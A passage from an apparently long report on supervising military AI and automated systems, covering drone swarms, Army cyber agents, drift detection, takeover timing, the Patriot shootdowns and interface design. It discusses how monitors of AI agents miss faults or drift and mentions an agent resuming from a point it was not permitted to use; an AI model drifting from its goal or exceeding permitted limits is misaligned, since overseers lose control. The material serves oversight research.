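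Even with waiting included, the formula is only a rough guide. It uses averages, so it doesn't account for moments when three units need help at once, and it treats neglect time as a property of the machine. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that the usual measure of neglect time combines what the robot can do with how long a person chooses to leave it alone, which makes older models too optimistic. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective working below their maximum capacity. A headquarters should therefore treat the estimate as an upper limit when deciding how many units to assign each monitor.

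The formula fails more seriously for agents that work together, because it requires units to be independent, so that one can safely run alone while the operator attends to another. If a supply agent passes a wrong figure to a strike agent, the error spreads while the operator is attending to something else. Two agents that are each working correctly can also conflict, as when their plans put the same battalion in different places. Six agents form 15 pairs and twelve form 66, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents.

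Coordination can also make supervision easier because one instruction can direct a whole group, which is how OFFSET allowed one person to command a swarm.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm in OFFSET's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles on a model of the town, and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software then chose suitable vehicles and sent them. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety and kept the network running.

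The researchers have workload data from twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Most of the others mixed real and simulated ones. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone and noise meter recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these readings into a workload estimate every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so the visual part of the estimate came from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft.

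Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. The share was much higher when the commander had to hurry. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team tried to keep all 91 real vehicles busy, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5%.

The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The communications network kept failing, and the commander was struggling to issue orders to 30 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles doesn't explain the overload, because later in that shift more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks at once and his workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

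Fan-out helps to explain this. The plan that launched the swarm on 16 November contained eight group tasks, so the commander at first supervised about eight things instead of 91. He lost that advantage when he had to choose vehicles one by one. One commander said he felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to keep real and simulated vehicles apart. He had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. He felt similarly overloaded when position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The team knew the display was wrong but kept giving orders, which he described as "flying blind."

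Adding a second commander had mixed effects. On the last shift, the two men divided the town between them. One said this reduced his workload, but the other said it increased his because he had to explain what he was doing and work out whose orders had caused what.

The study is good evidence that a skilled person can direct a large swarm through group orders without being overloaded for long, but weaker evidence about monitoring. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and practised for hours each week. The researchers measured the commanders' workload but did not test how many faults they noticed. No workload estimate fell into the range for too little work, so the results don't apply to an officer on a quiet night watch, who is more at risk of complacency.

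The number of units may also change during a watch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of drone swarms and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. When the swarm grew by two or four drones between clips, the volunteers generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size was constant. After similarly small decreases, their workload tended to stay high. A jump of eight drones made them less accurate. Watching these clips is very different from monitoring a real operation, but the results suggest that a monitor who takes over a colleague's units should receive them a few at a time where possible.

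### Supervising AI agents

A person monitoring robots can often see on a map that one has stopped. An AI agent that plans or analyses data leaves a trail of searches, notes and messages, which may be far too long to read. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people supervising software and web agents tended to rely on rules of thumb, anticipate trouble and check selectively, because they couldn't inspect everything an agent did in real time. The practical question is therefore which parts supervisors should check.

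In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks networks, set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for jobs such as data engineering. By October the task force had planned a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them into the Army's real network. The command loosens its limits in steps as the agents improve.

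*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that each AI agent has the same work role as a human specialist and checks in with the human team every day. Personnel watch the agents carry out routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. In October, the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people were still in the loop for all the work.

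Matching agents to human jobs gives the monitor a useful standard, because an experienced network analyst knows what a good analyst's work looks like. The agents' speed makes monitoring harder. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a human team checking in daily would have about three months of one officer's work to review each time, and could examine only a small part of it.

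Eubank also said that no agent had yet strayed, and he credited the command's tight limits. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the agents will behave under looser limits, because tight limits leave them few opportunities to stray. Each time the board relaxes a limit, people should watch the agent more closely for a while, although its good record will tempt them to watch it less.

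### Alarms and sampling

An alarm reduces the need for constant watching, but only for faults that someone anticipated. In the fighter case, for example, the low-fuel alert ignored the distance to an open runway. An alarm may not sound because all is well, or because it depends on the same bad data as the system it monitors.

Setting alarms to sound earlier usually produces more false ones, which use up the monitor's time. Working with robots that play football, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the standard calculation of fan-out ignores false alarms. Suppose each unit in the earlier example needs help after ten minutes but also raises one false alarm halfway through, which takes two minutes to investigate. The operator now has to attend to each unit every five minutes, so fan-out falls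 by almost half, from 6 to 5 ÷ 2 + 1, or 3.5.

False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones, as may have happened with the alerts about old intelligence before the strike in Minab. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how serious a missed fault would be. A monitor can tolerate several false warnings a day about a unit running out of fuel, but not about a late delivery of spare parts.

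Sampling can find faults that no alarm is set to detect. The monitor picks some of the system's recent actions and traces each one back to its reason and its data. She has to pick them at random because she would otherwise choose the ones that look odd, and bad changes often look ordinary. If a system changes 2,000 tasks a day and 1% of the changes have a bad reason, a monitor who checks 20 a day has an 18% chance of finding a bad one on the first day and a 76% chance within a week. As in plan review, sampling is useful against a persistent fault but may miss a single disastrous one, so she should check every change to a unit in the main attack and sample the rest.

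### Detecting drift

Alarms are of little use against objective drift, because a drifting system may take only permitted actions. A monitor has to compare the system's overall pattern of behavior with a record of its normal behavior. Richard and colleagues recommend making this record by running the system many times on the same task, with the same settings, tools and starting memory. The differences between runs show how much variation is normal.

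Software can then compare recent behaviour with this record. One approach that Richard and colleagues describe measures changes in which tools an agent uses with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a statistic usually scaled from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. For example, a planning system might normally make 40% of its queries to supply records, 30% to weather data and 30% to intelligence reports. If the shares over the past six hours were 70%, 15% and 15%, the divergence would be about 0.07. That is worth investigating if ordinary runs differ from one another by 0.01, but it is probably chance if they differ by 0.1.

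Some monitoring software keeps updating its baseline, which reduces false alarms when conditions change but can let a slow drift become part of the baseline. A fixed reference avoids this. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as it was when it passed its tests, and giving it a sample of the same live inputs. Suppose two runs of the twin typically give different outputs for four of 50 inputs. If the system in service differs from the twin on six, that could easily be chance, but if it differs on 15, its accumulated memory has probably changed its behaviour.

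None of these measures can distinguish drift from sensible adaptation. The twin's output may differ from that of the system in service only because the twin hasn't been updated to show that a bridge is down. If their outputs match, both may still be wrong in the same way about conditions that are new to both. Logs can show which memories and tools the system used before its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. A person still has to compare the new behaviour with the commander's intent.

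### What a monitor must know

Above all, an operator monitoring execution must know what normal behaviour looks like, and this depends on the phase of the operation. Suppose a system usually changes 40 tasks an hour on a quiet day and 200 during an attack. Then 200 changes an hour on a quiet day would be a warning sign, and so would 40 during an attack, when the low number could mean that the system has lost some of its data. An operator who has seen the system only in exercises should expect to misjudge at first what is normal in combat.

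The operator also needs to know the limits of the conditions in which the system was tested, in terms she can check during a watch. "Tested with supply reports up to four hours old" is more useful than "tested in realistic conditions". In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) argue that AI models are unlikely to work well outside their training, and that forces need operators who watch for patterns in how these systems behave. They compare these operators to mahouts, who handle elephants. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders drove burning, tar-covered pigs at his elephants, which panicked and fled. He later housed his elephants with pigs to get them used to the animals.

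The monitor should therefore pay closer attention in unfamiliar situations, even when the system still seems to be working well. She also has to know how old the information on her screen is, where to get information that doesn't depend on the system, and whom to call when the two conflict. If more units need her attention than she can follow, she should report that, because some of them are effectively unmonitored.

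## Taking over from the system

A takeover begins only when somebody acts on the fault a monitor has found. In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, the monitor worked out that four aircraft could not land at base C, and the takeover began when the duty officer ordered them to base D.

### Forms of takeover

The mildest takeover is a veto, which blocks one action and leaves the system running. A pause stops the system from issuing any new orders. An operator can also correct the system's goal and let it continue, or cancel its plan and replace it with another. Finally, people can go back to doing the whole task manually. The duty officer combined two of these when he replaced the plan for four aircraft and paused the system's runway assignments for them.

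| Form | Authority needed | Communications needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | Over that action | A link to the system | Seconds, before the action takes effect |
| Pause the system | Over everything the system directs | Links to the system and to units waiting for its orders | Seconds to stop it, but units may soon need new orders |
| Correct its goal | The commander's, or delegated by the commander | A link to the system and a way to see its next actions | Minutes, including a check that it has changed course |
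| Replace its plan | Over every unit in the plan | Links to all those units | Minutes to hours, unless a plan is ready |
| Return to manual work | All the authority the system was using | Links to units that don't run through the system | Minutes to start, then staff for as long as it lasts |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reports five conditions that a NATO working group set for control of an AI system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A stop button provides only the ability to affect the system's behaviour.

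Correcting the goal lets the system keep its work, but tests on civilian tasks suggest that the correction often fails. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route on a map, and added a requirement about 60% of the way through. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, met the full request in 55% of tasks. It would probably have failed some tasks even with the full request from the start, and newer models may do better. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. An operator who corrects a goal should therefore watch the next few actions closely and pause the system if they still serve the old goal.

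Replacing a plan requires care with the orders and work the old one has already produced. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes this problem for coding agents. When a user changes the plan, the server has to revoke the old run's authority, so that its output can no longer affect anything, while keeping the work that is still valid. A headquarters that replaces a convoy plan likewise has to cancel any queued orders, but it can keep the road survey. Richard and colleagues point out that a correction must reach every part of a system that depends on the old information, and that damage accumulates until the last copy has changed.

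### Fitting a takeover into the intervention window

A takeover succeeds only if four steps fit inside the intervention window:

detecting + rebuilding the picture + deciding + transmitting ≤ intervention window

The operator rebuilds a picture of the situation by working out what the system has done, where the units are and what will happen next. Transmitting an order ends when it reaches someone who can carry it out.

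Suppose a control system sends a convoy of heavy fuel trucks towards a bridge that can't bear their weight. The lead truck will pass the last turn-off 90 seconds after the new route appears on the screen of the operator monitoring the system. She takes 30 seconds to notice the change, 45 to find the convoy and check the bridge, and 20 to decide. Her order takes another 10 seconds to reach the driver. The total is 105 seconds, so the order arrives 15 seconds too late. The table compares possible design changes.

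| Design | Total time | Window | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105 s | 90 s | −15 s |
| Instant transmission | 95 s | 90 s | −5 s |
| Standing rule to halt at the turn-off if in doubt (deciding takes 5 s) | 90 s | 90 s | 0 s |
| Alert for every new route (detecting takes 10 s) | 85 s | 90 s | +5 s |
| Display of the convoy, the old and new routes and the bridge's limit (rebuilding takes 20 s) | 80 s | 90 s | +10 s |
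| New routes shown 30 s earlier, while the software is still comparing them | 105 s | 120 s | +15 s |
| Alert and display together | 60 s | 90 s | +30 s |

Showing routes to the human monitor earlier would save the convoy, but the monitor would also see many routes that the software never uses, and might stop looking at them. A better radio would not save the convoy, because transmission takes too small a share of the time.

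A margin of a few seconds isn't enough, because these times are averages. If the total time is normally distributed across occasions, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 37% of takeovers would still come too late with the alert alone, and about 2% with both the alert and the display.

Experiments with ships support the emphasis on time. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated ships and had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. They did worse with less time, with three vessels instead of one, and without a decision aid. Gamers and trained navigators performed about equally well. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five bored people more but had only minor effects on performance. Richard and colleagues also found that available time is consistently one of the strongest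 predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than experience.

The time needed to take over changes if the person with authority is somewhere else. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. In their most stressful cases, the captains recalled taking 3.1 minutes on average to arrive and understand the situation, with 8.1 minutes available. Although that left a margin, the estimates for an emergency went up to ten minutes. More experienced captains did not report being faster. Of 37 captains, 27 rated the officer's briefing in the stressful case effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms effective. These are memories from a small group of volunteers, but they suggest that a monitor who calls a duty officer should brief the officer in person instead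 of only forwarding an alarm.

### Why people are slow to take over

In the convoy case, rebuilding a picture of the situation takes the most time, and it tends to take longer for people who have been watching a system than for people who have been doing the work. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. In a presentation on automation, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into the difficulty of detecting that the automation has failed and the difficulty of then understanding the state of the system.

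Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the problem with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make decisions. According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, they compared five levels of automation, in which people worked alone, received suggestions, approved the program's decisions, could only veto them, or had no part in the task. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People lost less awareness when they had more control over the task. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing, because someone who works out a route knows more about it than someone who watches it appear.

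In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out whether this was a general pattern. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a function, or if it took on a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

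| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help while everything worked and to hurt when people had to do the task themselves again. Tau measures how consistently the rankings agree, so a value of −0.34 could go with a delay of two seconds or two minutes. Results also differed between experiments. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a study of 30 people, awareness tended to rise with automation, while recovery showed no consistent trend.

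The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure seems to come from only two experiments, so it is weak evidence for a precise boundary. The explanation is still plausible, because people who choose the actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a consistent result. Monitoring responses were faster when a computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept control of weapon release than under full automation.

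It is unclear how far these results apply to a headquarters. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students and automation that failed completely, whereas a planning system is more likely to keep producing plans that are partly wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such studies can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. In 2020 they reported experiments in a nuclear plant simulator that did not show the trade-off. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had defended the trade-off as a useful guide to design. The safest conclusion is that if headquarters staff must be able to take over a task, it helps to let them keep choosing some of the actions and to measure in exercises how long their takeovers take.

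### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist, writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is much harder. The automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

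During the invasion of Iraq, shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the descending aircraft met them.

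The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and little independent information. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relayed through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Newly trained operators were watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

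If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. The contributory factors listed by the British inquiry included the firing doctrine, the training, the classification criteria, the missing codes, the aircraft's transponder and the planning of its route.

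After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at once. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

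Standby paused the system but left its next action pending. The tactical director either didn't know that ending standby would fire a missile or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do.

He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for failing to see that supervising it was a different job from operating it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut the crews' training and experience, and training became largely rote drills. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if a person sits at the controls. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on earlier flaws in acquisition and software development,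 and uses the shootdowns as one of four cases for its theory about them. The explanations are compatible, since developers had built the all-or-nothing mode long before the Army trained the crews of 2003.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but approval often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown. By 2017, the Army had added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported that it had not substantially lengthened training.

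### When stopping is dangerous

Pausing a system is safe if the operation can wait in its current state, but a half-executed plan often cannot. Suppose two companies are crossing a river behind smoke. A control system directs the guns that lay the smoke and sends each company its order to move. The first company crosses from 05:00 to 05:10, the second crosses from 05:10 to 05:20, and a third is due to follow at 05:30. At 05:12 the monitor finds that the system has been using an old report and that the third company is an hour away. The duty officer pauses the system while the second company is still crossing.

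The guns receive no more orders, so the smoke soon thins. The second company halts in view of the enemy with half its vehicles on the bridge, while the first waits alone on the far bank. At 04:55 the same pause would have caused only a delay, and by 05:25 both companies would have been across and able to support each other. At 05:12 the better choice is to keep the smoke going, let the second company finish crossing, and cancel only the third company's move.

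That choice would be wrong if the monitor had instead found that the bridge was about to collapse. The officer therefore has to know roughly what the fault is before deciding how much to stop. If he doesn't have time to find out, he has to choose between two risks, and a prepared plan can help him choose.

Restarting the software doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, note that an interrupted agent repeats finished work if it starts over and may carry errors forward if it continues. In their tests with computer files, an agent could restore its saved state exactly and finish the task even when it had resumed from a point it was not permitted to use. *Safe to Resume* (2026) distinguishes the agent, which a rollback restores, from the outside world, which it does not. If someone at the river restored the system's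 state from 05:00, the software would show the first company on the near bank while its soldiers were under fire on the far one.

Some systems record each action so that people can later reverse it or compensate for it. An officer can recall a truck and send fuel to replace what it used, but a fired shell can't be recalled, and withdrawing the first company to cross a river might be more dangerous than leaving it on the far side.

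### Fallback plans and lost communications

A fallback plan tells units what to do if the system stops or someone takes it out of use. Some machines need only one such plan. The National Academies give the example of space equipment that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects certain conditions. A spacecraft can often wait in that mode for instructions, but a company of soldiers on a bridge cannot.

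The river crossing needs a different fallback for each phase. Before 05:00, everyone stays where they are. From 05:00 to 05:20, the guns keep up the smoke and the second company finishes crossing. After that, the first two companies hold the far bank and the third waits. The gunners need their own copy of the firing schedule, because a fallback can't rely on the paused system. Someone also has to update the fallbacks when the plan changes. If the crossing is delayed by half an hour but the fallback times stay the same, the guns may use up their smoke before anyone reaches the river.

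Lost communications can make a takeover only partly effective. Suppose the duty officer sends a new order to the guns and the three companies, and each has a 95% chance of receiving it. The chance that all four receive it is about 81%, so nearly one time in five at least one of them continues with the old plan. If an order to stop reaches the guns but not the second company, that company drives on without smoke. The officer can reduce this risk by setting a time for the change, such as 05:16, and using the minutes before it to follow up missing acknowledgements. This uses part of the intervention window, so it works only when there is time to spare.

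The officer may also lose the link to the system while the system can still reach the units. One safeguard is a permission that expires unless a person renews it, for example every ten minutes. If the units stopped when it expired, an enemy could halt the operation by jamming the link for ten minutes, and a sudden halt at 05:12 would be as dangerous as the pause. The units should instead switch to the fallback for the current phase.

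### Handing control back

While people are in control, the system's information about the operation can become out of date because they may give orders it doesn't receive. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a readable snapshot of the remaining work, the values needed for later steps and the evidence for completed steps. The agent can also pass a task to a person when it gets stuck. That person can read the snapshot instead of the whole history, and should update it before handing the task back.

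Returning control to the system in stages is safer than switching everything on at once. First, the staff correct the fault and enter what they did while they were in control. Then they run the system without letting it send orders, and compare its proposals with their own. If the system's proposals make sense, it can send orders with an officer's approval, and later regain its other permissions one at a time. The Patriot units had no such stages, and a single order took the launchers from standby to firing.

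Officers also need a suitable moment to hand control back to the system. At 05:12, officers who had taken over the river crossing would do better to finish it by hand, because checking the system's proposals would distract them. At 05:25, with both companies across, they would have more time to check them.

### What a person taking over must know

The person taking over must know what mode the system is in and what it will do when a pause ends. They also need to know which units depend on each other's timing, which fallback applies in the current phase, and how to reach the units if the system's communication links fail. Their authority must be clear beforehand, because calling to find out who may divert an aircraft could use up all the time available to act.

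Operators must also be able to do the work unaided, because otherwise they may be able to stop the system but can't replace it. This skill fades without practice. At the river, it means timing the smoke and the crossings with a map, a watch and a radio.

Staff working by hand will also be slower than the system. If the system changes 200 tasks an hour during an attack and the staff can manage 30, they have to know which 30 matter most. Units assigned to the other tasks should continue under their last valid orders or switch to their fallback plans. Someone has to tell them which to do, or they may wait for new orders from a system that is no longer sending any.

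## Designing a usable interface

A decision-support interface is the set of screens, alerts and controls that people use to see and act on what a planning or control system proposes. Its layout can determine whether an operator succeeds in taking over from the system, as in the case of the convoy and the weak bridge.

### What "usable" means

An interface for supervising a planning system needs a stricter usability test than whether it is pleasant and easy to learn. The test has five measures: correct acceptance (the share of good plans that reviewers accept), correct rejection (the share of bad plans that they reject), time per decision, workload and situation awareness. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and effort. To measure situation awareness, they can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask reviewers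 where the units are and what will happen next.

The invented figures below show why officers' liking for a screen is a poor substitute for these measures. Two groups of officers use different screens to review the same 100 plans, 80 good and 20 bad.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Bad plans rejected | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average time per plan | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
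| Average rating by users | 6.1 out of 7 | 5.3 out of 7 |

Officers prefer screen A and finish 100 minutes sooner on it, but they approve 12 bad plans, compared with five on screen B. They also reject four more good plans on screen B. Catching more bad plans is probably worth the extra time and rejections for strikes, but not for deliveries of spare parts. Reporting only the overall share of correct decisions, 84% on screen A and 87% on screen B, would obscure most of these differences.

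*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that when researchers added uncertainty information to a display for managing unmanned vehicles, operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the display, even though its usability appeared to fall.

Two Brazilian studies used weaker tests. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three air force fighter pilots rated 15 answers from language models on a five-point scale. Their ratings show whether the answers looked adequate, but not whether a pilot would notice a wrong one. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) compared another tool with four air force analysts on ten questions about doctrine. Three analysts got all ten right and one got eight, in 15 to 42 minutes. The tool got eight right in about seven minutes.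 The analysts worked without the tool, so this part of the study didn't measure how well they do when they use it, which a test of the interface would need to do.

### TADMUS: from two disasters to a display

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021), an Australian study of catastrophic decisions, gives the death toll as 290. The airliner was climbing, but some of the cruiser's crew reported that it was descending towards them. A year earlier, the commander of the frigate USS Stark had made the opposite mistake by not engaging an approaching aircraft that he thought was harmless. Its missiles killed many of his crew.

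Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that these two cases led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Navy needed a display that helped crews distinguish threats from harmless aircraft, because one that only made crews quicker to fire would have made another Stark less likely but another Vincennes more likely.

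The researchers began by analysing how a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer made decisions. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87% of the information exchanges in assessing a situation involved matching events to earlier experience, and another 12% involved constructing a story to explain unfamiliar events. When officers chose an action, 94% of their choices came from recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. Software that scored many options against weighted criteria would therefore have supported a method these officers rarely used.

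The analysis also showed that aircraft are hard to identify because about a dozen kinds of data are relevant, and two or three of them are rarely enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet is more suspicious, but many fly in between. Changes in an aircraft's height and speed can be more informative to an officer than any single reading.

The researchers then ran simulations with the Navy's existing displays and found that even experienced officers periodically lost track of the situation. They designed the new display to address the problems they had seen.

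| Problem in the simulations | Part of the new display |
|---|---|
| Officers forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending | An arrow next to its altitude, and a side view that replays its path |
| They concentrated on one aircraft and neglected others | A row of buttons in order of priority, which visibly move when the order changes |
| They forgot what they had already done about an aircraft | A timeline of planned actions, with the best time for each and a mark against those already taken |
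| They kept to their first assessment despite new information | A list of evidence for and against it, with unknowns and assumptions |

The researchers tested an early version with eight expert Navy teams. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios set near a coast, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added. The scenarios put the teams under time pressure, with many contacts (aircraft and ships) whose identity or intentions were unclear. At set moments, the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

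With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in a scenario, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or point their radars at more contacts, actions that other crews may see as provocation. They spent less time sharing basic data and asked fewer questions about speed and altitude.

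This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the researchers measured decisions that serving experts made under time pressure. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, but the researchers couldn't determine which parts of it had helped. They reported how often teams defended themselves in time, but not how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the mistake the Vincennes crew made.

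When the researchers revised the display after the test, they dropped a panel that compared each contact with known threats, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. Officers had asked to see the map on the same display and to be able to overrule the software's priorities and threat assessments.

A later test was to use eye tracking to record which parts of the display the tactical action officer looked at during critical minutes. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described plans to compare eight teams on an ordinary simulator with eight that had both the display and special training. That comparison alone couldn't separate the effect of the display from that of the training, so the plan also included data from five teams that had only the display.

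### Machine Speed C2: testing before building

A planning staff usually has more time than a ship's crew, but it is harder to tell whether its decisions are correct. Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project (2021–24) worked on this kind of planning. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes how the project generated 65 ideas, selected eight and turned some into prototypes.

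The researchers saved development time with the Wizard of Oz method, in which people imitate software that doesn't exist yet. In a January 2024 test, for example, team members stood in for part of a program meant to follow the planners' conversation and suggest questions for the AI. If planners had ignored the suggestions, the researchers could have dropped the idea before programming it.

The planners in that test used a tool called the Stakeholder Mapper to prepare for Operation Husky, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. They gave it an issue, and a language model drew a diagram of the groups with an interest in it. The tool showed a description of each group's position with a summary of the source text behind it. Each diagram took 10 to 15 minutes, so the planners carried on talking while they waited. The tool showed them groups they had not considered and led them to discuss how those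 groups might react.

A second tool, tested in March 2024, proposed "decisive conditions", the changes in a situation that would bring the commander closer to the desired end state. The planners doubted that some of its proposals were relevant and thought they followed too mechanically from the end state. The source display helped them work out where the proposals came from. The tool was supposed to start from weaknesses, but it had too little data on them and had relied mainly on the end state. Checking the sources took the planners extra time, but it exposed a fault that the developers could correct.

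Turner and colleagues conclude that planners and AI did better together than either would have alone. The test supports this only weakly, because it involved just two planners, both former officers on the research team. They knew the scenario well, had produced some of the input data and faced no time pressure. Turner and colleagues recommend testing next with a new scenario, new participants and less time.

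### Comparing plans

A screen that shows plans side by side saves the reviewer from having to remember one while reading another. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes comparing plans by their probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and showing in which phase each plan has an advantage or disadvantage. The breakdown by phase can reveal problems that totals hide. If two plans have equal expected losses, but nearly all of one plan's losses come at a river crossing, the commander may be able to improve that plan with more smoke there.

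A comparison table contains only what somebody told the software to compare. In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, a table of flight times and fuel would have made the top-ranked plan look best, because it would have had no row for the patrol over the strait. A reviewer should be able to add a row, such as "relieves the patrol", which the screen marks "not assessed" until a person or the software fills it in. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Brazilian design that would also list each option's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions.

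Schubert and colleagues suggest that their simulator could sometimes present plans as it finds them, so the list may still be growing while the reviewer reads it. The screen should then show the search's progress, for example "1,200 of 4,500 plans simulated", so that nobody mistakes the best plan so far for the final result. Schubert and colleagues leave open how best to group and display the results.

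### Source, age, uncertainty and assumptions

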